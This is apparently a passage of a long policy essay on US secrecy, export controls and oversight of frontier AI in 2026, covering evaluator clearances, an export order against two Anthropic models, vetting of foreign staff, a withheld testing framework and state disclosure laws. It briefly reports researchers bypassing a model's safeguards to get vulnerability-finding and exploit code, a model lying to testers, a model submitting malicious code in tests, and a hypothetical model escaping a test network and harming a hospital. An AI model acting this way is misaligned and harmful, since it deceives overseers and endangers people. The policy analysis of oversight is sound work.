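A supporter of classification could accept that these studies were valuable and propose giving the evaluators clearances. They might then learn more in some ways than they do now. Companies might show cleared inspectors the training methods that AISI could not see, and a law could require OpenAI to disclose what it withheld from METR. AI Frontiers favours government testing earlier in a model's development and suggests that clearances for key staff at some companies might be appropriate.

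The first difficulty would be eligibility, since most evaluators would need American citizenship, a sponsor and a need to know. METR published its report 44 days after the end of the week it studied. A new team could not have started until the following spring, because the wait for a Top Secret clearance has recently been eight months. The government would need to clear a pool of evaluators before anyone knew what had gone wrong or who would be best at investigating it.

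Cleared evaluators would also depend on the government's goodwill. METR already depends on OpenAI's goodwill, which is a serious weakness. But a researcher whom OpenAI turns away can look for work at another lab or publish a study of a released model. An agency that withdrew an evaluator's clearance would shut that person out of every frontier lab at once. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which would be hard to guarantee if officials decided who could audit.

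Cleared AI teams could replicate each other's work, much as Los Alamos and Livermore, the two main American weapons design laboratories, have long reviewed each other's work on warheads. They would probably catch many ordinary mistakes, but they would be less likely to catch those that everyone in a small group shared, such as a mistaken belief that a certain kind of simulated test predicts real behaviour. An academic who doubts AISI's 60% figure can now read how the researchers obtained it and try something similar on a public model. If the method were secret, the academic would have at most the number.

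Nuclear history is a discouraging precedent for foreign institutes. British scientists worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 still cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Full cooperation resumed only with an agreement in 1958. A similar agreement on AI could let AISI continue its work, and Britain would be among the countries most likely to get one. Institutes in countries with weaker ties to the United States would have to accept American assurances about models their own citizens use.

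The evaluators would also need permission to publish their findings. AISI and Anthropic handled confidential material without state secrecy. A few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, a larger group read redacted ones, and AISI published its methods, numbers and short extracts. METR is to review the incident as well. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar arrangements, in which some auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report, and the public gets a summary or redacted version. An auditor who broke this kind of confidentiality agreement would face a lawsuit rather than prison, and no official could block a finding because it embarrassed the government.

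Under classification, officials would decide how much of a cleared evaluator's report to release. They could release a great deal, as the NNSA did when it wrote its list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's uncleared staff could use. But that list covered one subject and followed a year of testing, and Anthropic wanted it. An evaluator who found that a model lied to its testers would need officials to prepare a version for uncleared readers quickly, perhaps against the wishes of the company and of the agency using the model.

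## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's frontier models. It acted under export law and did not classify anything. The ban covered some of the engineers who had built the models and the British evaluators who had helped test their safeguards.

### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald.

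Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After their report reached the government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

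The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) sets out both accounts.

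Anthropic later tried Amazon's requests on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, foreign hackers could still use other models to get anything this bypass had exposed, despite the order. But Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at hacking than all but the most skilled humans, and it had warned that someone would probably find a much broader bypass of Fable 5 eventually. The government therefore had a reason to worry about future bypasses, even if this one was minor.

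More than 100 security experts asked the administration that Sunday to lift the order. They argued that Mythos was good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took a strong tool away from network defenders (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

In a new letter on 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. Anthropic could now give the model to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Read literally, the letter let an Anthropic engineer from India use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not the safer version made for the public.

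The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

If the order had lasted another month, the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, would have needed a licence. The Commerce Department might well have granted one, but Anthropic would have had to apply before anybody knew that the tests would find something important.

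### A clearance rule without the clearance

A security clearance depends on an investigation of each person, but Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality and residence alone. It treated permanent residents as Americans, as export law normally does. A Canadian engineer on a work visa who had spent a year building Fable 5 could not lawfully use it, while an American with large debts and friends in a foreign intelligence service could have, if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for Americans.

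The order was also not subject to the limits on classification. Lutnick did not have to show that the government controlled the models, describe the expected damage or get other departments to agree, and his order had no end date. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so a company's request for a licence gets more scrutiny than the Commerce Department's decision to require one.

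Like other export controls, though, the order left Americans free to share what they knew about the models.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

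It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export at all. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power today. The government's best reply is probably that rivals with access to a model can copy its abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

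The government's legal argument is strongest for the part of the order that covers Anthropic's own staff, which is also the part that most resembled a clearance rule. Engineers who work directly with the weights receive the technology itself, and the Harvard essay accepts that this is probably a release. The department would still have to show that the model is controlled technology, and it had never before claimed that a model as a whole was.

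Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot, much as it dropped the *Progressive* case after the secret was published. The threat of controls is still useful to the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department can limit their models if they don't join the voluntary testing scheme in the June executive order.

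Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. The public learned the wording of this letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, contrasts the American approach with that of the European Union, whose officials can demand access to AI models under a published law. RUSI also expects the shutdown to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on Chinese ones that anybody can download. The order would then have driven foreign customers away from American companies without denying those customers advanced AI.

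### The proposal to bar foreign staff

The export order revived US labs' fear that the government would bar their foreign employees from frontier models altogether, an issue the labs thought they had resolved. Administration officials had suggested such a ban earlier. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report by The Information that the ban was left out of the June executive order because industry objected. After the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that American leadership depended on hiring the best people from anywhere.

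A week before the letter, President Trump had signed a gentler policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with companies that wanted help protecting their most advanced AI. The help could include sharing intelligence about threats, securing data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

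No company has to accept this help. The memorandum does not explain what would make an employee unsuitable or tell labs to reject people because of their nationality. But it calls for a classified annex, and the public cannot check whether the annex goes further. Within about a week, the administration both offered to help labs check their employees individually and ordered one lab to lock out its foreign employees as a group.

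### A team of 100

No frontier lab publishes how many of its researchers are foreign citizens. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Recent graduates are likely to include a higher share of non-citizens than senior staff. The National Security Policy Center (2026) reports that international students earned nearly 60% of American doctorates in AI-related subjects over the past decade.

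Many immigrants have become citizens, so these figures overstate how many people a citizens-only rule would exclude. Suppose a team of 100 includes 64 immigrants, slightly fewer than CSET's figure implies because that figure also counts Americans who studied abroad. Suppose also, as a guess, that between a quarter and a half of the 64 have become citizens and that half of the rest are permanent residents. The table shows how many people each rule would exclude, and how many individual vetting would exclude if it rejected one person in twenty.

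| Rule | If half of the immigrants are citizens | If a quarter are |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 32 | 48 |
| Citizens and permanent residents, as in the June order | 16 | 24 |
| Individual vetting of all 100 | 5 | 5 |

A citizens-only rule would therefore remove roughly 40 people. The damage could be out of proportion to the headcount, because small groups inside a lab often know one part of a system much better than anyone else. If three people understand how to keep a large training run stable, and the rule removes 40 of the 100 regardless of their roles, the chance that all three can stay is about 21%.

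In the earlier illustration, where secrecy set Chinese labs back by four months in 24, it widened the American lead only if it slowed American research by less than 17%. Losing 40% of a team might cut its output by less than 40%, particularly now that AI writes most of the labs' code, but even a 20% drop in output would shrink the American lead. Labs could try to hire more citizens, but they would all be competing for the same people. International students make up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*.

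### Checking people individually

Defence contractors and chip companies have employed foreigners on sensitive work for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see which technology and how the company will check. Just Security recommends the same for AI labs, with deeper checks for people who could do more harm. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests for weapons knowledge would also have to answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance investigation.

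Labs would also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Most companies need only log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

Under California law, a lab that pays another firm to investigate an employee must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee ask for a copy of the report, which could warn a spy. Under the June memorandum, the government could do the sensitive part of the investigation itself and give the lab only a recommendation. This would solve the lab's problem but could leave an innocent employee worse off than someone refused a security clearance, who is normally entitled to written reasons and an appeal. An engineer who lost access because an investigator confused them with somebody else might never learn of the mistake.

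Nationality would still matter for some work. Export rules let companies share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. Each would need a separate licence application and could not do the controlled work while it was pending. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse these licences. Just Security therefore expects labs to exclude Chinese citizens from some weapons-related safety tests, though not from frontier models in general. This would hurt safety testing, but much less than the June order did.

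### China's controls

China has proposed export controls that would still allow the kind of foreign use that Lutnick's order stopped. The draft, which its commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

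The draft would also exempt technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption suits Chinese labs, which have won users worldwide by giving their models away. It also avoids the mistake American officials made with nuclear reactor data in the early 1950s. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

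China places stricter controls on people who work in AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because the officials feared they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. DeepSeek's reported collection of employees' passports fits the same policy.

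These limits harm China less than a nationality rule would harm the United States, because Chinese labs recruit mostly at home. Even so, Chinese researchers learn less from foreign colleagues they cannot visit, and someone working in California may hesitate to take a job in Beijing if it means handing over their passport. American labs benefit from that hesitation only while they can offer the same person interesting work.

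### Spies, relatives and departures

The case for restricting foreign staff starts from the fact that an employee with legitimate access can defeat very good computer security. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's files, was a Chinese citizen. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, and the authorities can pressure relatives who still live in China. At a 2023 trial in Brooklyn, prosecutors described how Chinese agents had pressed a former official wanted in China to return by flying his elderly father to the United States. The same method could work on someone with access to model weights.

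Citizenship is a poor guide to who is vulnerable to this pressure, however. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai can be threatened in the same way as a colleague on a visa, whereas a Canadian with no family in China cannot. Citizens also spy without being threatened. At Los Alamos, a citizens-only rule would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, who was British by then, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were born in New York and also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The same rule would have kept Enrico Fermi, still an Italian citizen, from leading the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

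Individual vetting can find the naturalised citizen under pressure and clear the Canadian. But it sometimes fails, as it did with Fuchs, so labs still need to limit how much any one employee can copy. For most jobs at a frontier lab, these two measures together would probably prevent more theft than a nationality rule, and labs would lose far fewer people. The argument for excluding citizens of rival states is strongest for the few jobs that allow someone to remove the weights, because one mistake there could give away a whole model.

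How many researchers would leave for China is uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later, despite travel restrictions and visa trouble. This suggests that researchers will put up with inconvenience, but those 87 could still do frontier research in the United States, and a ban would take away that reason for staying. Carnegie also notes that China now offers far more opportunities for such work than it did five or ten years ago. One Chinese researcher left Anthropic partly because of its statements about China but went to Google, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Researchers could not avoid a rule that covered every American lab by moving from one to another.

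A single departure can matter a great deal. In 1950 the US government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of communist ties. It kept him in the country for five years, until much of what he knew was out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led the development of ballistic missiles. The government had judged Qian individually, so replacing nationality rules with vetting could still lead to such a mistake. A nationality rule, however, would push out many people at once, including those nobody suspected.

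## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The June letter to Anthropic covered only two models. Since August the government has also had general rules for examining new frontier models before release. The White House has refused to publish these rules, so people outside a few companies and agencies do not know exactly which models they cover or how officials decide.

### What the June order set up

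Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, gave officials until 1 August to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets the model. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does, partly so they can protect critical infrastructure.

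The order states that it gives no power to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one, because the order cites no statute and courts would quickly block a permit system without a statutory basis.

Think tanks on both the right and the left doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser,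 called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The threat of export controls makes the framework work much like a regulation.

### What the government has withheld

Officials met the 1 August deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would see the details. A White House official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

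Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining "closed" or "advanced". Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct a 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use of it. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported.

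The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also requested the names of the companies involved, the legal basis for the framework, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

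Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. It had blacked out nearly everything except evidence that two White House technology officials had joined the discussion, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

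That refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises both. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, the only record the government identified on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI labs naming trusted partners that could get early access to a covered model. The oldest message dates from 25 June, so officials were approving early users five weeks before they had finished the framework.

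The letter gives national security as one ground for withholding the framework, which applies only if the framework is properly classified. But an official called it unclassified in August. That official may have overlooked a classified passage, or somebody may have classified the framework later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a member of the public has asked for it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. The letter predicts "grave damage" from disclosure, a phrase that doesn't match the wording for any of the three classification levels.

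In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed three questions that outsiders still could not answer: which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests of Claude Mythos 5 depended on access from the developer. If the framework forbids such access during the 30 days, the institute has less time to find faults before release.

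### Who needs to read a rule

One argument for publishing the framework is that the companies it affects need to know its criteria. A start-up that loses a contract because a rival got a new model six weeks earlier may suspect that officials favoured the rival. Without knowing how officials choose trusted partners, it can neither show this nor change its own security to qualify. The large developers that saw the draft do not have this problem, which is why Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees the secrecy as helping them.

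Courts act only when someone with a real injury brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had monitored them. A few months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order for Americans' phone records under a different law. The American Civil Liberties Union could then show that the government had collected records of its calls, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond the statute. Nobody outside the government could have obtained that ruling before the leak, although the programme was just as unlawful then.

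Congress can demand secret documents, but most members never see them, even though they vote on the laws that secret programmes rely on. GOLD EAGLE depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September, and an official said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The administration was asking Congress to renew the law but had not published the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE.

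State legislators have a similar problem. Protect Democracy argued that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government already required. Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported the lawsuit in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026).

Few voters would read a seven-page framework themselves, so they depend on all of these people. They learn about a bad rule when a company complains, a judge strikes it down or a candidate attacks it. The government sent its refusal four days before the November midterm elections, so candidates could criticise the secrecy but not the framework itself.

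American courts have accepted much of this reasoning. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the Obama administration to release a presidential directive on foreign aid. She described the government's position as governance by "secret law" and rejected its claim that the directive was a confidential presidential communication. The government makes the same claim about some of the AI records. But the foreign aid directive was unclassified, and judges rarely overrule officials who say that disclosure would harm national security. Protect Democracy's best chance is probably to get part of the framework released.

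### Would publication help rivals?

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A good test of hacking ability may contain a working attack, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tests which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. These reasons don't apply to rules about how long a review lasts or who hears a complaint.

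| Part of the framework | What publication could give a rival or evader | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Attack methods, and a way to cheat | Cleared evaluators |
| Threshold for coverage | A target to stay just below | Developers, Congress, outside evaluators |
| Names of trusted partners | A list of places from which to steal a model | Competitors and auditors |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Very little | Any company that might apply |
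| Length of review and right to object | Nothing | Developers and investors |
| Limits on the government's use of the model | Some idea of what its agencies might do | Congress and the public |
| Legal authority | Nothing | Courts and everyone else |

The threshold is the difficult case. If the government announced that it would review any model able to break into a certain kind of network unaided, a developer might keep its model just short of that ability. But a particular score would be hard to aim for without knowing the test questions. The European Union publishes its main threshold for extra duties on general-purpose AI, 10²⁵ operations in training, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used a published figure. Both are easier to evade than a test with secret questions.

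Evasion is also an odd worry for a voluntary scheme, since a developer can avoid review by declining to take part. If officials fear evasion because companies cannot really decline, the scheme is compulsory and officials should tell companies the rule. The press has already reported the simplest way to avoid review, which is to publish the weights. A Chinese lab that releases an open model above the threshold stays outside the framework whether or not it knows the threshold.

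Three days after the executive order, the administration published its memorandum on protecting AI labs and kept only an annex classified. It could do the same with the testing framework, putting the tests and perhaps the exact threshold in a classified annex. Its claim that it cannot safely release any part of the seven pages is hard to believe, because the order already discloses the 30-day period and the existence of trusted partners.

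### State disclosure laws

Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish some information that a federal secrecy rule might hide. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect certain whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

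If the federal government validly classified information that these laws required a company to disclose, federal law would override the state requirement. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and a state cannot punish a company for refusing to commit a federal crime. California's SB 53 also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security, provided it describes the redaction as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A lab could therefore be freed from some of its duty to inform Californians by signing a confidentiality agreement with the NSA, even if nothing were classified.

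Suppose a lab tests a new model for the NSA under a classified contract. The model escapes from the test network and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient is badly hurt. Without the contract, the lab would have to tell California within 15 days what had happened. Because the work is classified, the lab might instead be able to report only that an incident had occurred, or nothing at all if the test's existence was secret. California's emergency office, which receives the reports, could not ask the right questions without cleared staff. An Illinois auditor would need a clearance too, and the federal government would decide who got one.

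Most frontier research is still outside this conflict. Officials cannot classify work that a company does with its own money, so the state laws apply to it in full. A born-secret statute for AI would change that by overriding state law wherever the two conflicted. Congress could soften the effect by requiring the government to give security clearances to a few officials in each state, as it already does to share some warnings about terrorism and cyberattacks.

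The voluntary framework has much less force. An executive order that cites no statute cannot normally override a state law. President Trump issued a separate order against state AI laws, but its effect depends on the courts, and local lawmakers in both parties told Axios that they would keep passing such laws.

### Whistleblowers

An employee who wanted to report a danger would face a harder choice than the company. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If the evidence were classified, taking it to the attorney general could be a crime, and the state's protection against dismissal would be little help to an employee facing prison. The employee could still report to a federal authority, but only to an official cleared to receive the report.

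Federal law also protects people who disclose classified wrongdoing to an inspector general or another authorised recipient, but not those who take it to a newspaper. People who work on classified models need a clearance to keep their jobs. Taking away a whistleblower's clearance in retaliation is illegal, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), so the employee would normally have to complain to the government that withdrew the clearance.

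These channels work best when the company is at fault. An engineer who learns that a lab has hidden a dangerous test result from the NSA can tell the NSA's inspector general, who has strong reason to act. If the NSA knows about the result and wants to use the model anyway, the engineer has fewer places to report the problem.

### Too many secrets

Much of this conflict would disappear if officials classified only information whose release would cause real harm, but people who have worked inside the system say that officials classify far more. Erwin Griswold argued for the government in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971. Eighteen years later he wrote that he had seen no trace of a threat to national security from the publication, and that officials engaged in "massive overclassification", mostly to avoid embarrassment.

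In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan examined the whole classification system. Its members, who included Jesse Helms, one of the most conservative senators, and John Deutch, a former CIA director, were unanimous. They called secrecy a form of government regulation whose extent the public cannot see. About three million people in government and industry could classify information, mostly by copying markings from existing secrets into new documents. The commission wanted Congress to set classification rules by statute, but Congress has never done so, and presidents still set them by order.

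The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, counted roughly 49 million decisions to repeat existing secrets in new documents in fiscal 2017. It later stopped publishing a total because agencies could not reliably count decisions made in email and other electronic records. In 2022 Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told two senators that faults in the classification system were harming national security as well as democracy, since they kept agencies from sharing information in time.

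Appeals provide better evidence than totals, because someone reviews the documents again. A panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals from people who have asked for declassification, and since 1996 it has released at least some further text from roughly seven in ten of the documents it has ruled on. This rate can't be applied to all secrets, because people appeal over documents they think the government has little reason to withhold, and many of those documents are decades old. Still, the panel's members come from the agencies that keep the secrets, and even they have usually found that a colleague withheld too much.

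Officials have a stronger incentive to classify than to release, because releasing a real secret may end a career, while classifying a harmless memo carries almost no risk. AI makes this worse because no one can be sure what a rival might do with a safety finding. Officials judging a new training method would probably choose secrecy when in doubt, as Admiral Inman did with the phasorphone.

The public also cannot count on records requests to correct the errors quickly. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*. In that time, a developer could put five models through a 30-day review, one after another.

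### What oversight could do

Congressional committees are the strongest check on secret programmes, since they can see classified material and cut a programme's funding. But members who find something wrong may be unable to disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned colleagues that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law. He could not say what the interpretation was. Congress renewed the law, and two years later Snowden's leak revealed that the government was using it to collect phone records.

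A committee can also publish an unclassified summary. The Senate committee that examined the Data Encryption Standard did so in 1978, but cryptographers did not learn for decades how short a key the NSA had wanted. The value of a summary depends on the committee's willingness to argue over each omission. For AI tests, a useful summary would at least give the kinds of danger tested, how many models exceeded the threshold, and how often officials delayed a release.

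The NSA, Commerce and Treasury have inspectors general, who can investigate inside their agencies without waiting for a complaint. The White House has none, and it includes the Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered Protect Democracy's request. An inspector general could examine how the NSA tests a model but might have no access to the people who choose its trusted partners. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, and a judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

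The current declassification panel is too slow for AI because an appeal can take years. Congress could create a faster one for frontier models, with some members from outside the executive branch, and require it to decide within weeks. The new panel would need AI researchers with clearances, who are scarce. Even so, if it could order officials to release a safety finding, it would help outside researchers more than the other remedies would, because the committees and inspectors general seldom publish technical details.

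Sunset dates put the burden on those who want to keep a power. Because the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats was about to expire, Protect Democracy could tell the court that Congress needed the GOLD EAGLE documents soon. But the same law lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods without settling the arguments about it. A sunset for individual AI secrets would be more useful than one for a whole law. The Moynihan Commission proposed ten years as the normal limit on secrecy, which is far too long for a training method that a rival may discover in months. A threshold could become public as soon as an open model passed it, since anyone could then study a model with the abilities that worried the government.

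### The executive and the favoured company

A secret programme lets the president's officials delay a company's product, choose its first customers and use its best model before anyone else. They could use these powers for political ends. The order refers to requirements on the government's "use" of a model during the 30 days, but leaves those requirements to the unpublished framework. The public therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may only test a new hacking model or may also use it to break into foreign networks.

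Allen points out that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. RUSI recounts that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If officials had instead found that Anthropic's next model failed a secret test, the company would have struggled to show that the dispute was the reason. RUSI also thinks that labs are easier to pressure when they negotiate with the government one at a time, without a shared standard.

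The same secrecy can help one company at the expense of others. Trusted partners get weeks or months of practice with a model, and the government becomes an important customer of the developer it works with most. If officials later built a single national project, the government would also protect the chosen lab from competitors, and voters and investors could not check whether the lab deserved that protection.

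Supporters of government control reply that private labs are even less accountable, because nobody elects their executives and the labs decide for themselves what to test and disclose. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with Trump in September on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the message to the companies included "police yourselves".

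*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six labs set deadlines in December. By 31 December, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

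The reply is right that labs answer to too few people. A president at least has to face Congress and the courts, and a law could give government inspectors real powers inside the labs. But those powers do not require secrecy about the rules or the results. The main checks on a lab today are state regulators, reporters, competitors, employees who are free to leave and talk, and people who sue. Classification would weaken all of them and replace them with officials who have their own reasons to hide mistakes.

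This can happen in a lawsuit. A family harmed by a private lab's model can sue and demand the company's records. If the records were classified, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In that case, three widows sued over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge. The government declassified the report in the 1990s. It contained almost nothing about the equipment, but it recorded that the Air Force had failed to make a modification meant to stop the engines from overheating.

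## The 2026 pause on AI research into code-breaking

The June export order and the testing framework dealt with finished models. Later in 2026, the government asked three companies to stop research that used AI to find mathematical weaknesses in encryption. No official is publicly known to have classified anything, but the companies reportedly stopped, and the NSA began drafting rules about who could continue. This is the closest the government has come to classifying private AI research.

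### From published attacks to a standstill

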